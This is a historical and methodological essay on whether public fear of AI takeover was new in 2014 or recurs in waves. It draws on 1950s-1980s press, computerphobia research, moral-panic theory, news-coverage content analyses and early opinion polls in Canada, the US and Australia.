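In 1946 most of the experts who spoke up tried to calm the public. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace creative thinking, Mauchly agreed, and the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to object to the term "electronic brain". Exceptions included William Grey Walter, a pioneer of cybernetics, who in 1948 saw "something sinister" in the new "mechanical monsters". The fear of 2014 differed in this respect, because scientists supplied the frightening phrases themselves.

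### Office computers and *Life* magazine

Office workers began to worry when American businesses started installing computers in the early 1950s. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s that Charles Yood, a historian then working on a doctorate there, found in IBM's archives. Before a company bought a computer, efficiency experts usually asked its employees what they did each day, and the employees concluded that the computer would replace them. Managers promised that nobody would lose a job, but few people believed them.

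Nearly everything in Yood's account concerns jobs, status or dignity. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. In another, an executive grows tearful over the button that does the first job he ever had. Senior managers were reluctant to hand over their data because they thought they would lose authority to the young men who ran the computers, rather than to the machines. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, the office computer fires the entire research department and the head of the company, but the scene is still a joke about people losing their jobs.

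Yood writes that these fears proved largely unwarranted. He cites a government study of 20 companies in 1961, which found that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer were laid off. He adds that the figure is a little misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

Worry about jobs did rise and fall in this period, and Atkinson's testimony gives the dates. A committee of Congress held long hearings on automation in 1955. President Kennedy, in the recession of 1961, called full employment in an age of automation the major domestic challenge of the decade, and President Johnson appointed a national commission in 1964. Then the economy recovered and people dropped the subject. It came back after the severe recession of the early 1980s, when the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers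 to the horses that tractors had made unnecessary. This is the best evidence of recurring waves that this side of the debate has offered, with dated rises, at least one dated fall and a plausible cause in the business cycle. But it is evidence about jobs, and there is no obvious reason why fear of being ruled by machines should grow in a recession.

In the spring of 1961, *Life* magazine ran a feature called "The Machines Are Taking Over", a title that could have come from 2014. The subtitle began with work ("Computers Outdo Man at His Work"), and so did the article, judging by the long extracts on Carr's blog. Its writer, Warren R. Young, described computers moving from factories into engineering, finance and business, where they would make middle managers obsolete. He wrote that they were also composing pop songs and "Beatnik poems".

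Young went further than the cartoonists. He thought the American economy was nearing "the point of no return in its reliance on computers". He also described the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built at Cornell University to learn to recognise shapes. It was so complex that Rosenblatt could no longer predict how it would react to a new problem, which was the difficulty Wiener had raised about the checkers program. One expert assured Young that humans would remain supreme "if they take care". Young contrasted this assurance with a joke that computer designers were telling, in which a weary programmer asks his machine whether there is a God and the machine prints "THERE IS NOW".

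That is takeover fear, in one of America's most popular magazines, though there is less of it than the title suggests. Carr was picking out unsettling passages, so the article as a whole may be less fearful still. Ten years later the mood seems to have been more subdued. Martin quotes a *New York Times* reporter who wrote in August 1971 that the computer had been less useful than its supporters supposed and not "anywhere near as harmful as its detractors would have people believe". Two articles ten years apart can't establish that the fear peaked and then declined, but they are consistent with that pattern.

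### Computerphobia

In March 2015 the journalist Adrienne LaFrance described another episode in *The Atlantic*, in an article that Nextgov also ran as *Remember 'Computerphobia?'*. As personal computers spread in the early 1980s, talk of "computerphobia", meaning fear of or hostility to computers, became common in magazines, training manuals and advertisements. LaFrance saw it as one of the bursts of anxiety that accompany any big technological change. She compared it with worries that smartphones make people stupid or lazy, but did not connect it with the warnings from Hawking and Musk.

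She was probably right not to. A 1983 cover story in *Personal Computing* divided the phobia into fear of breaking the computer, losing power, looking stupid and lacking control. Its author, Charles Rubin, advised sufferers to read the documentation carefully and remember that "you're in charge, not the computer". That advice suited people who were nervous about using a computer, not people who expected machines to enslave humanity. A longer definition, in the 1996 book *Women and Computers*, does include the feeling that one could "become a slave" to the machine, but lists it alongside a fear of touching the machine and a reluctance to talk about it. Discover's *Look Back* describes a December 1980 article by John Leo, whose "computerphobes" feared for their privacy, their jobs and the nation's literacy, and suspected grocers of using the barcodes on cereal boxes to cheat them.

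Psychologists also took up the term. *Fear of Falling Behind and the Medicalization of Computer Attitudes* (Sanvitale, 2019) reports that they had produced almost 300 articles and dissertations on the subject by the end of the 1980s, with a peak in 1985 and 1986. The US Department of Education paid for a Computerphobia Reduction Program from 1985 to 1988, though its organisers admitted that students "did not flock in droves" to be treated.

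Ginevra Sanvitale, a historian of technology, argues that the label "computerphobia" turned a social objection into a personal disorder. In the 1960s, Berkeley students used computer punch cards as a symbol in protests against the standardisation of education and society. They objected to what institutions did with computers and were not afraid of the machines. Twenty years later, psychologists' questionnaires counted similar opinions as symptoms. One item scored people as having a negative attitude if they believed that a "technology elite" would hold power in future. That is a political forecast about people, and someone could believe it without being anxious about computers. Counts of computerphobes therefore exaggerate how many people were afraid of computers, and are almost no help in estimating how many feared a takeover.

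Fear of a machine takeover appears only once in Sanvitale's material. Allen Schmieder, an official at the Department of Education, opened a 1981 speech to teachers by recalling doomsayers who had warned that "machines were going to take over". He expected his audience to know the idea, and presented it as something other people had believed.

According to LaFrance, the word "computerphobia" went out of fashion in the 1990s, when people began to worry about cyberspace. Its rise in the early 1980s and fall about ten years later fit the wave claim. However, this pattern describes the use of the word and the number of studies, not necessarily the level of fear. Millions of people were using a computer for the first time in those years, and most of them wanted to know how to work it.

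The writers who identified these earlier waves looked for frightened articles, which exist for most decades. Nobody on this side of the argument counted the calm ones, so they showed that fear of AI takeover is old, but not how common it usually was.

### Was it a moral panic?

Bell used the term "moral panic", and Atkinson used a similar one, "techno-panic". Stanley Cohen made the idea of moral panic well known in 1972 with a study of how British newspapers, police and courts reacted to fights between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, at seaside resorts. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out the five criteria that sociologists now usually apply: concern, consensus, hostility, disproportion and volatility. The alarm of 2014 to 2016 only partly meets these criteria.

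For fear of AI takeover to have surged, concern must have risen measurably above its usual level. It did rise among journalists, donors and some researchers. ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the announcement of a debate that June, went further, saying the fears had "gripped the popular imagination". It gave blockbuster films as part of the reason, but films show what the public was offered, and surveys are needed to tell whether the public worried more.

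There was no *consensus*, meaning agreement among a large part of society, or of some group within it, that the threat is real and serious. Dietterich and Horvitz called the risk very small, and the experts in Sherman's article thought the worry overblown. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for panics confined to one group, so a critic could say that the circle around the new institutes panicked. That would be a much smaller claim than Atkinson's, which was about the public.

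*Hostility* is the criterion that fits worst. In a moral panic, people blame a group of wrongdoers, whom Cohen called "folk devils", and often want to protect somebody, usually the young. ConnectSafely's *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics* lists harm to children, bodies, morals, privacy, minds, jobs and relationships among the fears in past panics over technology, but not being ruled by machines. The obvious villains in 2014 were machines that nobody had built, and Musk gave research grants to the people trying to build them. The clearest hostility was toward the worriers. In January 2016, after a month of public voting, ITIF (2016) gave its annual Luddite Award, named after the English machine-breakers, to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had "stirred fear and hysteria".

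The fourth criterion, *disproportion*, is the one sociologists argue about, because applying it requires knowing how big the threat really is. Sometimes that is possible. ConnectSafely notes that when a television programme spread alarm about online predators around 2004, cases in which such contact led to physical abuse were relatively rare. There are no cases of AI takeover to count, so Atkinson's judgement that the fear was excessive depended on his forecast that machines would stay feeble (people would be lucky, he wrote, to get one that could make them a sandwich) and his confidence that people would never build unsafe ones. AI has since advanced far faster than he expected, which removes one of his two reasons for calling the fear disproportionate but doesn't show that the fear was justified.

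Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest some indirect tests of whether concern is disproportionate, such as whether attention to a threat grew while the threat itself stayed the same. It is hard to say that the threat stayed the same in 2014, since Selman and others pointed to real advances in machine perception that came just before the alarm. Press coverage was clearly disproportionate in a narrower sense, because it exaggerated what the researchers had written, whatever the true size of the risk. Popular Science compared the mild wording of the January 2015 open letter with the headlines about it and accused the BBC of printing a falsehood.

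The remaining criterion is *volatility*, meaning that a panic starts and ends suddenly. The wave claim and the theory of moral panics both predict this. The start was sudden enough, since most of the famous warnings came between May 2014 and January 2015. The end is harder to find. In January 2018, more than three and a half years after Hawking's article, Atkinson testified that the United States was in the "Rising Panic" stage, with the peak still to come. He set no date for the fall and said that various outside factors could shift it. Because his cycle has no time limit, we can't use it to distinguish a permanent rise from one that has yet to reverse.

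## What news coverage shows

Newspaper archives can show when journalists started writing more about an AI takeover and whether they later lost interest. The longest count is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had commissioned the AAAI panel of 2009. They searched everything *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million articles. This period includes 28 years before Hawking's article and two years after it, so the count has the baseline that commentators in 2014 and 2015 lacked.

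### How the count worked

A program picked out every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 of them. Fast and Horvitz then hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at 15 cents a paragraph. Three workers read each paragraph and rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also went through a list of hopes and concerns and ticked any that the paragraph expressed.

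The list included loss of control, with Skynet, the computer network that turns against humanity in the *Terminator* films, as an example. It also included a harmful "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that they transform human life and might replace or kill people. Takeover fear includes both concerns, but Fast and Horvitz discuss only the trend in the first, so their main figure probably leaves out some of this fear.

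The workers often disagreed about which concerns a paragraph expressed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three needed to tick a concern before it counted. They tested the possible rules on a different label, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for it.

| Votes required | Labelled paragraphs that really expressed the concern (precision) | Genuine paragraphs that the rule kept (recall) |
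|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The recall figures are a little too high because they leave out any paragraph that all three workers missed. Requiring two votes would have produced no false labels in this test, but it would have missed two-fifths of the genuine cases. Many of the concerns were rare, so Fast and Horvitz required only one vote and accepted that about one label in five might be wrong.

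They then grouped the paragraphs back into articles and counted an article as expressing fear of losing control if at least one of its paragraphs did. Each year's share is the number of these articles divided by the number of articles about AI.

### More coverage and a larger fearful share

Coverage of AI fell after 1987, at the start of an "AI winter", a period when the field lost funding and interest. It reached its lowest level in 1995 and began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast wrote in a post for the technology site HackerNoon that articles discussing AI made up more than four times as large a share of what the newspaper published in 2016 as in 2009.

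The overall tone of coverage hardly changed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds increased together after 2009. But the share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control more than tripled from its 1980s level, which Fast called perhaps the most surprising result. Other themes also grew, including worries about jobs and machines without ethics, and hope for better healthcare.

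So attention and share both rose, unlike in the invented newspaper whose fearful share halved as its coverage grew.

The count can't be used to test the comparison with the 1950s that Sherman made in *Fortune*. Fast and Horvitz tried to extend it back to 1956 using the short abstracts that the newspaper keeps for older articles. They found only 40 that mentioned AI, the first from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots, which they judged too few to analyse. Their search terms would also have missed much of the early alarm, because journalists then wrote about "electronic brains".

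### How far to trust the tripling

Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, which is fewer than eight a year and under 3% of the paragraphs they collected. The starting level is especially uncertain because the data for the 1980s cover only 1986 to 1989, when such mentions were rarer than they later became. A newspaper that averages four such passages a year will often print two in one year and six in another by chance, a threefold difference. Comparing groups of years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

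The error rate is also uncertain, because Fast and Horvitz measured it on military uses, and people can recognise a killer drone more easily than a loss of control. Even a low error rate matters a lot when true cases are rare. If each worker wrongly ticked loss of control in one paragraph out of 200, the one-vote rule would give a false label to about 120 of the 8,000 paragraphs, which is more than half of 231. However, errors spread evenly over the years would add about the same amount to the share each year, so they would make a real rise look smaller. Errors would create a false rise only if recent paragraphs were easier to misread.

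Counting an article when just one paragraph expresses the fear could more easily create a false rise. Suppose the fear appears in 2% of paragraphs about AI every year. An article with one paragraph about AI then has a 2% chance of being counted, while an article with five has a chance of nearly 10%. If articles shifted from mentioning AI in passing to covering it as their main subject, as seems likely, the share of articles counted would have risen even if the fear appeared in the same percentage of paragraphs about AI.

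An article also counted if it raised the possibility of losing control in order to dismiss it. One of Fast and Horvitz's examples is a 2009 article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It was about Horvitz's own AAAI panel, which was largely sceptical about the danger.

Together, these problems make the figure of three very rough. A real rise is still the more likely explanation, because careless ticking, the most obvious source of error, would tend to hide a rise. But the rise was in one newspaper. Fast and Horvitz wrote that the trends suggest an increase "in public belief" that people may soon be able to build dangerous AI, but only surveys could show that.

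### Did the rise begin in 2009 or in 2014?

Attention to AI in *The New York Times* began rising in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking's article, so the famous warnings can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz were unsure of the cause, but they noted that the rise followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, and a front-page story about the AAAI panel.

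The researchers say only that the fear became far more common in news coverage "in recent years". Their examples don't show when the increase began, since one is the article about the 2009 panel and another names Musk and Hawking as people who worry.

Fast and Horvitz also used their labelled paragraphs to train a program to recognise fear of losing control, then ran it on every post on the discussion site Reddit that mentioned "artificial intelligence" from 2010 to 2015. In a sample of 100 posts, the program was right about 80% of the time. The proportion of posts expressing this fear rose, and Fast and Horvitz report that the trend mirrored the one in the newspaper over the same years. If so, at least part of the newspaper's rise came after 2010, though it may have come gradually or mostly in 2014 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz have released their data, so another researcher could recount the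 articles year by year and check whether the rise still appears under a two-vote rule.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence that ordinary people felt the same way. Reddit's users are not a random sample of the public, and many of them may have been discussing the same news stories. The program had also been trained on journalists' expressions of fear, so it would have detected fear more easily in posts that used journalists' phrases than in posts that put the worry differently.

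### Why the two multiples do not make twelve

It is tempting to combine the two findings. If AI coverage quadrupled and the fearful share of it tripled, then articles about losing control should have become twelve times as common. The arithmetic behind this is sound in principle:

articles voicing the fear = all articles × proportion about AI × share of those voicing the fear

But the two increases are measured from different dates. The quadrupling is from 2009 to 2016, and the tripling is from the 1980s to recent years. The table shows how both findings could hold for an invented newspaper that publishes 100,000 articles a year.

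| | 1988 | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion about AI | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Articles about AI | 400 | 200 | 800 |
| Share voicing fear of losing control | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| Articles voicing that fear | 8 | 10 | 48 |

The proportion of this newspaper's articles that were about AI quadrupled after 2009, and the share of those AI articles that were fearful tripled after 1988. The number of fearful articles grew sixfold from 1988 and less than fivefold from 2009. Most of the increase in the fearful share had happened by 2009, and nearly all the growth in fearful articles after that came from the newspaper writing more about AI.

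If the share had instead stayed at 2% until 2009, there would have been 4 fearful articles that year and 48 in 2016, a twelvefold rise that a reader who remembered 2009 would have noticed. How sudden the alarm would have looked in print therefore depends heavily on when the share rose, which is still unsettled.

### When other newspapers followed

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five American newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They drew a sample of 399 articles in proportion to each year's output and had trained students read them in full. The percentages they report imply these yearly numbers:

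| 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 24 | 67 | 123 | 142 |

Because of the way Chuan and colleagues sampled, these small numbers follow the growth in the newspapers' full coverage. Coverage more than doubled between 2009 and 2014, then grew nearly sevenfold in the next two years. Fast and Horvitz found a far smaller rise, even though most of the articles in both studies came from *The New York Times*. The most likely reason is that Fast and Horvitz also searched for "robot", a word that was already common in 2009, and measured AI articles as a share of everything published. Their data also stop in May 2016, while Chuan and colleagues counted the whole year.

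Two later counts also put the steepest growth after 2014. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that a news database listed as mainly about AI. They found very few from 2010 to 2015, then a steady increase from about 2016 to a peak in 2019. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles from ten technology sites and shows a jump in January 2016. The articles came from the sites' dedicated AI pages, so part of that jump may only reflect when sites opened those pages.

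These dates are compatible with a rise from 2009, because coverage that doubles from a very low level still looks flat on a chart scaled to the 2019 peak. But people who felt in 2015 that AI was suddenly everywhere were noticing a real increase, which began before the famous warnings and sped up a great deal after them.

The warnings may not have caused that acceleration. About two-thirds of the articles that Chuan and colleagues read touched on business. People from companies were the most frequent sources, appearing in 65% of articles, compared with 29% for scientists. Benefits came up slightly more often than risks. The risks mentioned most often were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and loss of privacy. Journalists discussed threats to human existence and runaway machines more vaguely than jobs or privacy.

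Chuan and colleagues found that the proportion of articles touching on "threat" reached a record in 2018. This is unlikely to be a fluke, because 2018 had the largest sample and small samples produce extreme values more easily. The earlier years have so few articles that a single one changes the 2014 figure by ten percentage points. The finding's weakness is that the researchers don't say what kinds of threat they included.

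### Whether the fearful share fell back

Fast and Horvitz's data end two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, too early to distinguish a temporary spike from a lasting increase. That distinction has to rest on the later studies, although none of them used the same label.

Vicsek and colleagues found that attention to AI declined after 2019, but that even during the dip the three newspapers printed substantially more about it than in the first half of the 2010s. Attention then surged in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

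The share of fearful coverage seems to have followed a different pattern. In a study by Vicsek and colleagues, trained students read 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that were centrally about AI. Only a few mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity. The students put 9% in a category for unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", while 53% discussed AI's shortcomings. Mass job losses, a common topic in the 2010s, came up in five articles. The word "superintelligence", the title of Bostrom's book, had almost disappeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise the idea.

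For comparison, "threat" was the main topic of 34 of the 399 articles that Chuan and colleagues read, or about 9%, and more than four-fifths of their sample came from 2016 to 2018. The two figures are only weak evidence that the share fell by 2021, because having "threat" as a main topic is not the same as mentioning human extinction. A fall would make sense, though, because Vicsek and colleagues describe 2021 and 2022 as a time of disillusionment, when journalists were writing that AI had delivered less than its makers had promised. One of the articles described it as "clunky and erratic", which makes it hard to imagine AI ruling the world.

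News coverage of AI mentioned danger more often again after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites in the United States, Britain and India, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. A program labelled each sentence about AI by the situation it described, such as a warning or a risk. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the proportion containing at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

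Here the growth in coverage and the growth in the share of articles with some language of danger are measured from the same date, so they can be combined. The number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 377, or roughly seven and a half times as many. Nearly all of the increase came from the sixfold growth in coverage, while the larger share added only about a fifth. A daily reader of these sites would have seen many more alarming articles about AI in the spring of 2023 than a year earlier, even though the typical article had become only slightly more alarming.

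Articles also mentioned AI more often after the release, which could have raised the share in the way described for *The New York Times*. But danger-related labels also grew as a proportion of all labels, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Longer discussions of AI alone would not produce that increase.

Most of this danger may not have been about a takeover. Ryazanov and colleagues read 400 of the sentences with danger-related labels and found that much of the change came from fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences according to one reader and from 16% to 30.5% according to the other. Some of those sentences could be about a takeover, since a journalist might refer to it in passing as "the dangers of AI", but they could also be about almost any other threat.

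Over a longer period, news coverage focused more on other dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms described in online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, so it provides little evidence about newspapers such as *The New York Times*.

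*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* reports no separate topic for losing control in any period, but it sorted thousands of articles into at most 14 topics, which would easily hide a small theme inside a larger one. Government and regulation became more prominent after ChatGPT. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, drew on millions of news articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and on interviews with people who work in AI. They found that whether to slow AI down or speed it up was one of three central debates. Fear of a takeover is one reason to want AI to slow down, but worry about jobs may be another.

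The later evidence therefore fits a series of waves better than a single spike or a lasting increase. Frightening coverage seems to have risen while AI appeared to be advancing quickly and fallen when it disappointed. This reading is tentative because it combines studies that used different newspapers and definitions, and because the low point depends largely on one year in three American dailies.

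Google search data are less helpful because they measure attention, not fear. Ryazanov and colleagues show that searches for "AI" and "ChatGPT" rose enormously after ChatGPT's release, but their chart covers only October 2021 to October 2023, too late to show what happened in 2014. Fast and Horvitz mention research that tracks cultural change by counting words in 200 years of digitised books, but they did not apply the method to AI. Like Nerlich's keyword search of newspapers, it would not separate ridicule from alarm.

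### Killer robots and product launches

Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, thought the research pointed against the view, held by many computer scientists, that journalists have been obsessed with killer robots all along. He accepted that some articles carry a picture from *The Terminator*. His article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap".

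A 2018 study of British news, led by J. Scott Brennen at the institute, found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found that most described coverage as largely positive and concerned with economics. *A Longitudinal Analysis* discusses work by Garvey and Maskal, who named the supposed effect of negative coverage on public concern "Terminator Syndrome", then found that the coverage was mostly positive.

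These results are good evidence that frightening stories did not dominate the news. They are much weaker evidence about fear of AI takeover, because tone scores don't identify what an article is negative about. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, for example, shows that liberal American outlets were more negative about AI than conservative ones, mainly because of concern that it would worsen social bias. Coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd, an event unrelated to AI takeover.

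Frightening stories about AI can also be common even when most coverage is positive. The University of Delaware thesis *From Skynet to Siri* (2018) examined three major newspapers and a cable news network, and found that most of their stories about AI were positive. The two most common ways of presenting AI were as social progress and as runaway science, in the manner of Frankenstein's monster.

The complaint about sensational reporting is strongest for the open letter of January 2015. Some reporters turned its mild wording into a warning of catastrophe, as Popular Science objected at the time. A count like Fast and Horvitz's includes such distortions, because the workers labelled what the journalist had written and never saw the letter. So few passages in a typical year were about losing control that four or five such articles would have been enough to raise the fearful share noticeably.

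## What people told pollsters before 1987

Pollsters were asking the public about computers by the early 1960s, when few people outside the field knew the term "artificial intelligence." Their polls show what people believed more directly than old headlines about electronic brains, which only record what editors printed. If many people already expected computers to rule them, the fear of 2014 was less new than it looked.

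### A useful tool and an awesome machine

Robert Lee published the results of an American national survey in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970). Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson date the survey to 1963 in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (1987). Lee found two separate attitudes: a view of the computer as a useful tool for human purposes, and a feeling of awe and inferiority toward it as a thinking machine that acted on its own.

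Lee described these attitudes as independent, meaning that a person's view on one did not help predict their view on the other. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 people.

| | In awe of a thinking machine | Not in awe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks computers are useful | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Does not think so | 80 | 120 | 200 |

In both rows, 40% of people are in awe, so awe is not simply the opposite of approval.

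Many other pollsters asked mainly whether computers did good or harm. Because approval of computers was independent of awe at them, approval could have risen for twenty years without any fall in awe. A high score for usefulness is therefore not evidence that few people were afraid.

People can be in awe of a machine, and even think it cleverer than they are, without fearing that it will take over, a distinction Turing had already drawn in 1951. Lee's survey is good evidence that some Americans saw the computer as more than a calculator in 1963, but it does not show how many expected it to take control.

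### Canadians on computers taking over

The question closest to takeover fear comes from a Canadian poll. In June 1971 a polling company interviewed 1,030 people across the country for the federal Department of Communications, which wanted to know whether Canadians would accept computer terminals in their homes. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972) reports the percentages who agreed and disagreed with the following statements, among others. The rest had no opinion.

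| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will cause unemployment | 70 | 24 |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62 | 29 |
| There is almost no limit to what computers can do | 54 | 30 |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43 | 38 |
| Computers threaten our personal privacy | 37 | 48 |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 35 | 50 |
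| Computers will take over our personal lives | 28 | 60 |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 14 | 77 |

More than a quarter of Canadians agreed that computers would "take over" something, at a time when only 13% reported any direct contact with one. For a random sample of this size, the true figure was probably between 25% and 31%. Only 4% agreed strongly. Agreement was highest among women aged 50 and over (40%) and lowest among women under 30 (17%), and more than twice as common in the poorest households as in the richest.

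However, the statement was about "our personal lives", not humanity. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements by how similarly people respond to them. The statement about taking over fell into a group with statements about unemployment, people thinking less, and individuals becoming numbers. Statements about the computer's powers, such as thinking like a human or making better decisions, formed a different group, which the researchers labelled "Supermachine". The groups were loose, and all seven together accounted for only 53% of the variation in people's answers.

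In its 1971 draft *The Public Looks at Computer Services*, the Social Survey Research Centre gave each respondent a fear score based on nine worries, one of which was computers taking over.

| | Least fearful | Most fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will take over our personal lives | 1% | 79% |
| Computers can think the way humans can | 10% | 15% |
| Computers can make some important decisions better than people | 44% | 30% |

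The gap in the top row is partly automatic, because that statement, unlike the other two, counted towards the score. The most fearful Canadians were hardly more likely than the least fearful to believe that computers could think like people, and they were less likely to think computers made good decisions. Most of the Canadians who were worried in 1971 did not believe computers could match human thinking, whereas the warnings of 2014 were about machines that outwit people.

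Respondents seem to have been thinking of records and the people who kept them. The belief that personal information was likely to leak from computer files was the best single predictor of a high score on the factor that included computers taking over. The researchers conjectured in their draft that people's hostility was "not directed at the hardware itself" but mainly at whoever would control it.

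Some people did have machines in mind. In late 1970, before the survey, the company held small discussion groups in Toronto and Montreal. Its list of the fears raised in Montreal includes "man being taken over by 'robots'", and people there also spoke of the computer as a kind of supreme being. But the researchers used the language of takeover very freely. Their final report cited the 37% who saw a threat to privacy as further evidence of a fear of "man" being taken over by "machine", much the same mistake that headline writers made later.

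The Canadian figures also allow a rough check on Lee's finding of independence. The most fearful group was slightly more likely than the least fearful to call computers important in scientific research (87% against 80%), so people could fear computers and still think them useful. But the most fearful were far less likely to expect computers to improve education (42% against 75%). The researchers reported a very strong inverse relation between fear and general acceptance of computers. Much of this relation was built into the acceptance score, because nine of its nineteen statements were the nine worries counted in reverse.

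### Data banks and depersonalisation in the United States

American pollsters in the 1970s asked more about computers' effects on people than about what computers might do by themselves. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented computing professionals, worked with *Time* magazine to survey a national sample. According to Reese and colleagues, a little more than half of the respondents thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, while a larger share believed computers would improve life. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short article in the magazine *Computer*, probably describes the same survey.

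Of these ideas, dependence is the closest to a loss of control, and it was part of Warwick's warning in the 1990s. But people can depend on computers, as they do on electricity, without suspecting that computers have plans of their own.

In the summer of 1972, the Berkeley political scientists Todd La Porte and Daniel Metlay surveyed a random sample of 980 Californian adults about twelve technologies that might come into wider use. *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reported that the least popular, less welcome even than altering people's genes, was a plan to store masses of information about the public on computers so that government and business administrators could consult it quickly. Respondents wanted the public to have the most say in deciding how such information was used, and believed it had the least. They objected to a loss of control, but they thought officials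 and executives had taken it.

Two years later, La Porte and Metlay questioned 316 new people and re-interviewed 472 of the original ones. In *Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974), they reported that 73% thought computers had made life better and about 15% thought they had made it worse. They also asked whether more technology would help with ten social problems, from crime to the cost of living. The privacy of personal records was the only problem where more people expected technology to hurt than to help.

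David Ahl, who ran the magazine *Creative Computing*, surveyed 843 people in the United States and Germany between February and July 1975. The sample was not random, and about a third of the respondents had training or experience in computing. The proportion of young respondents is unclear, because Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* describes 36% as young people or students, but the table of results in *Creative Computing* lists 543 young people and 300 adults, which would make the young 64%.

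Ahl introduced the survey by asking whether people saw the computer as "Slave or dictator?", but none of the 17 statements addressed that directly. The closest was "a person cannot escape the influence of computers" (Creative Computing, 1976). About 92% of adults agreed, almost the same share as in the AFIPS and *Time* survey. Such high agreement suggests that people took this as a plain fact about modern life. Ahl concluded that they did not feel "particularly threatened".

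The apparent early trend in Ahl's results could easily come from a difference in who was surveyed, without anyone having changed their mind. In 1971, 54% of Americans agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. In 1975, 37% of Ahl's adults agreed, and Creative Computing called the 17-point drop "a rather positive shift in attitude". But the 1971 figure comes from a national sample, while Ahl's comes from people in two countries who knew far more about computers than most.

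Privacy was still the leading worry at the end of the decade. In a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris, 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, but slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*. About 80% believed computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly.

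### Australia, Illinois and Texas in the early 1980s

Perry Morrison compared Australian opinion with Lee's results and thought that attitudes might have become more negative. In *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (Morrison, 1983), he reported that Australians were very worried about losing jobs and being dehumanised, and felt "disquiet over the control computers could exercise over their lives". This phrase describes computers as being in control, so it is closer to a fear of takeover than anything in the American surveys of the 1970s. But it could also describe a computer refusing someone a loan under rules that a bank wrote.

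Morrison's result is weak evidence that fear rose in the 1970s. Morrison dated the possible change to the previous decade because Lee's article appeared in 1970, but if Lee's interviews took place in 1963, the gap was closer to twenty years. The contrast might also reflect a lasting difference between Australians and Americans. The Canadian survey shows that such disquiet was already common in at least one country by 1971.

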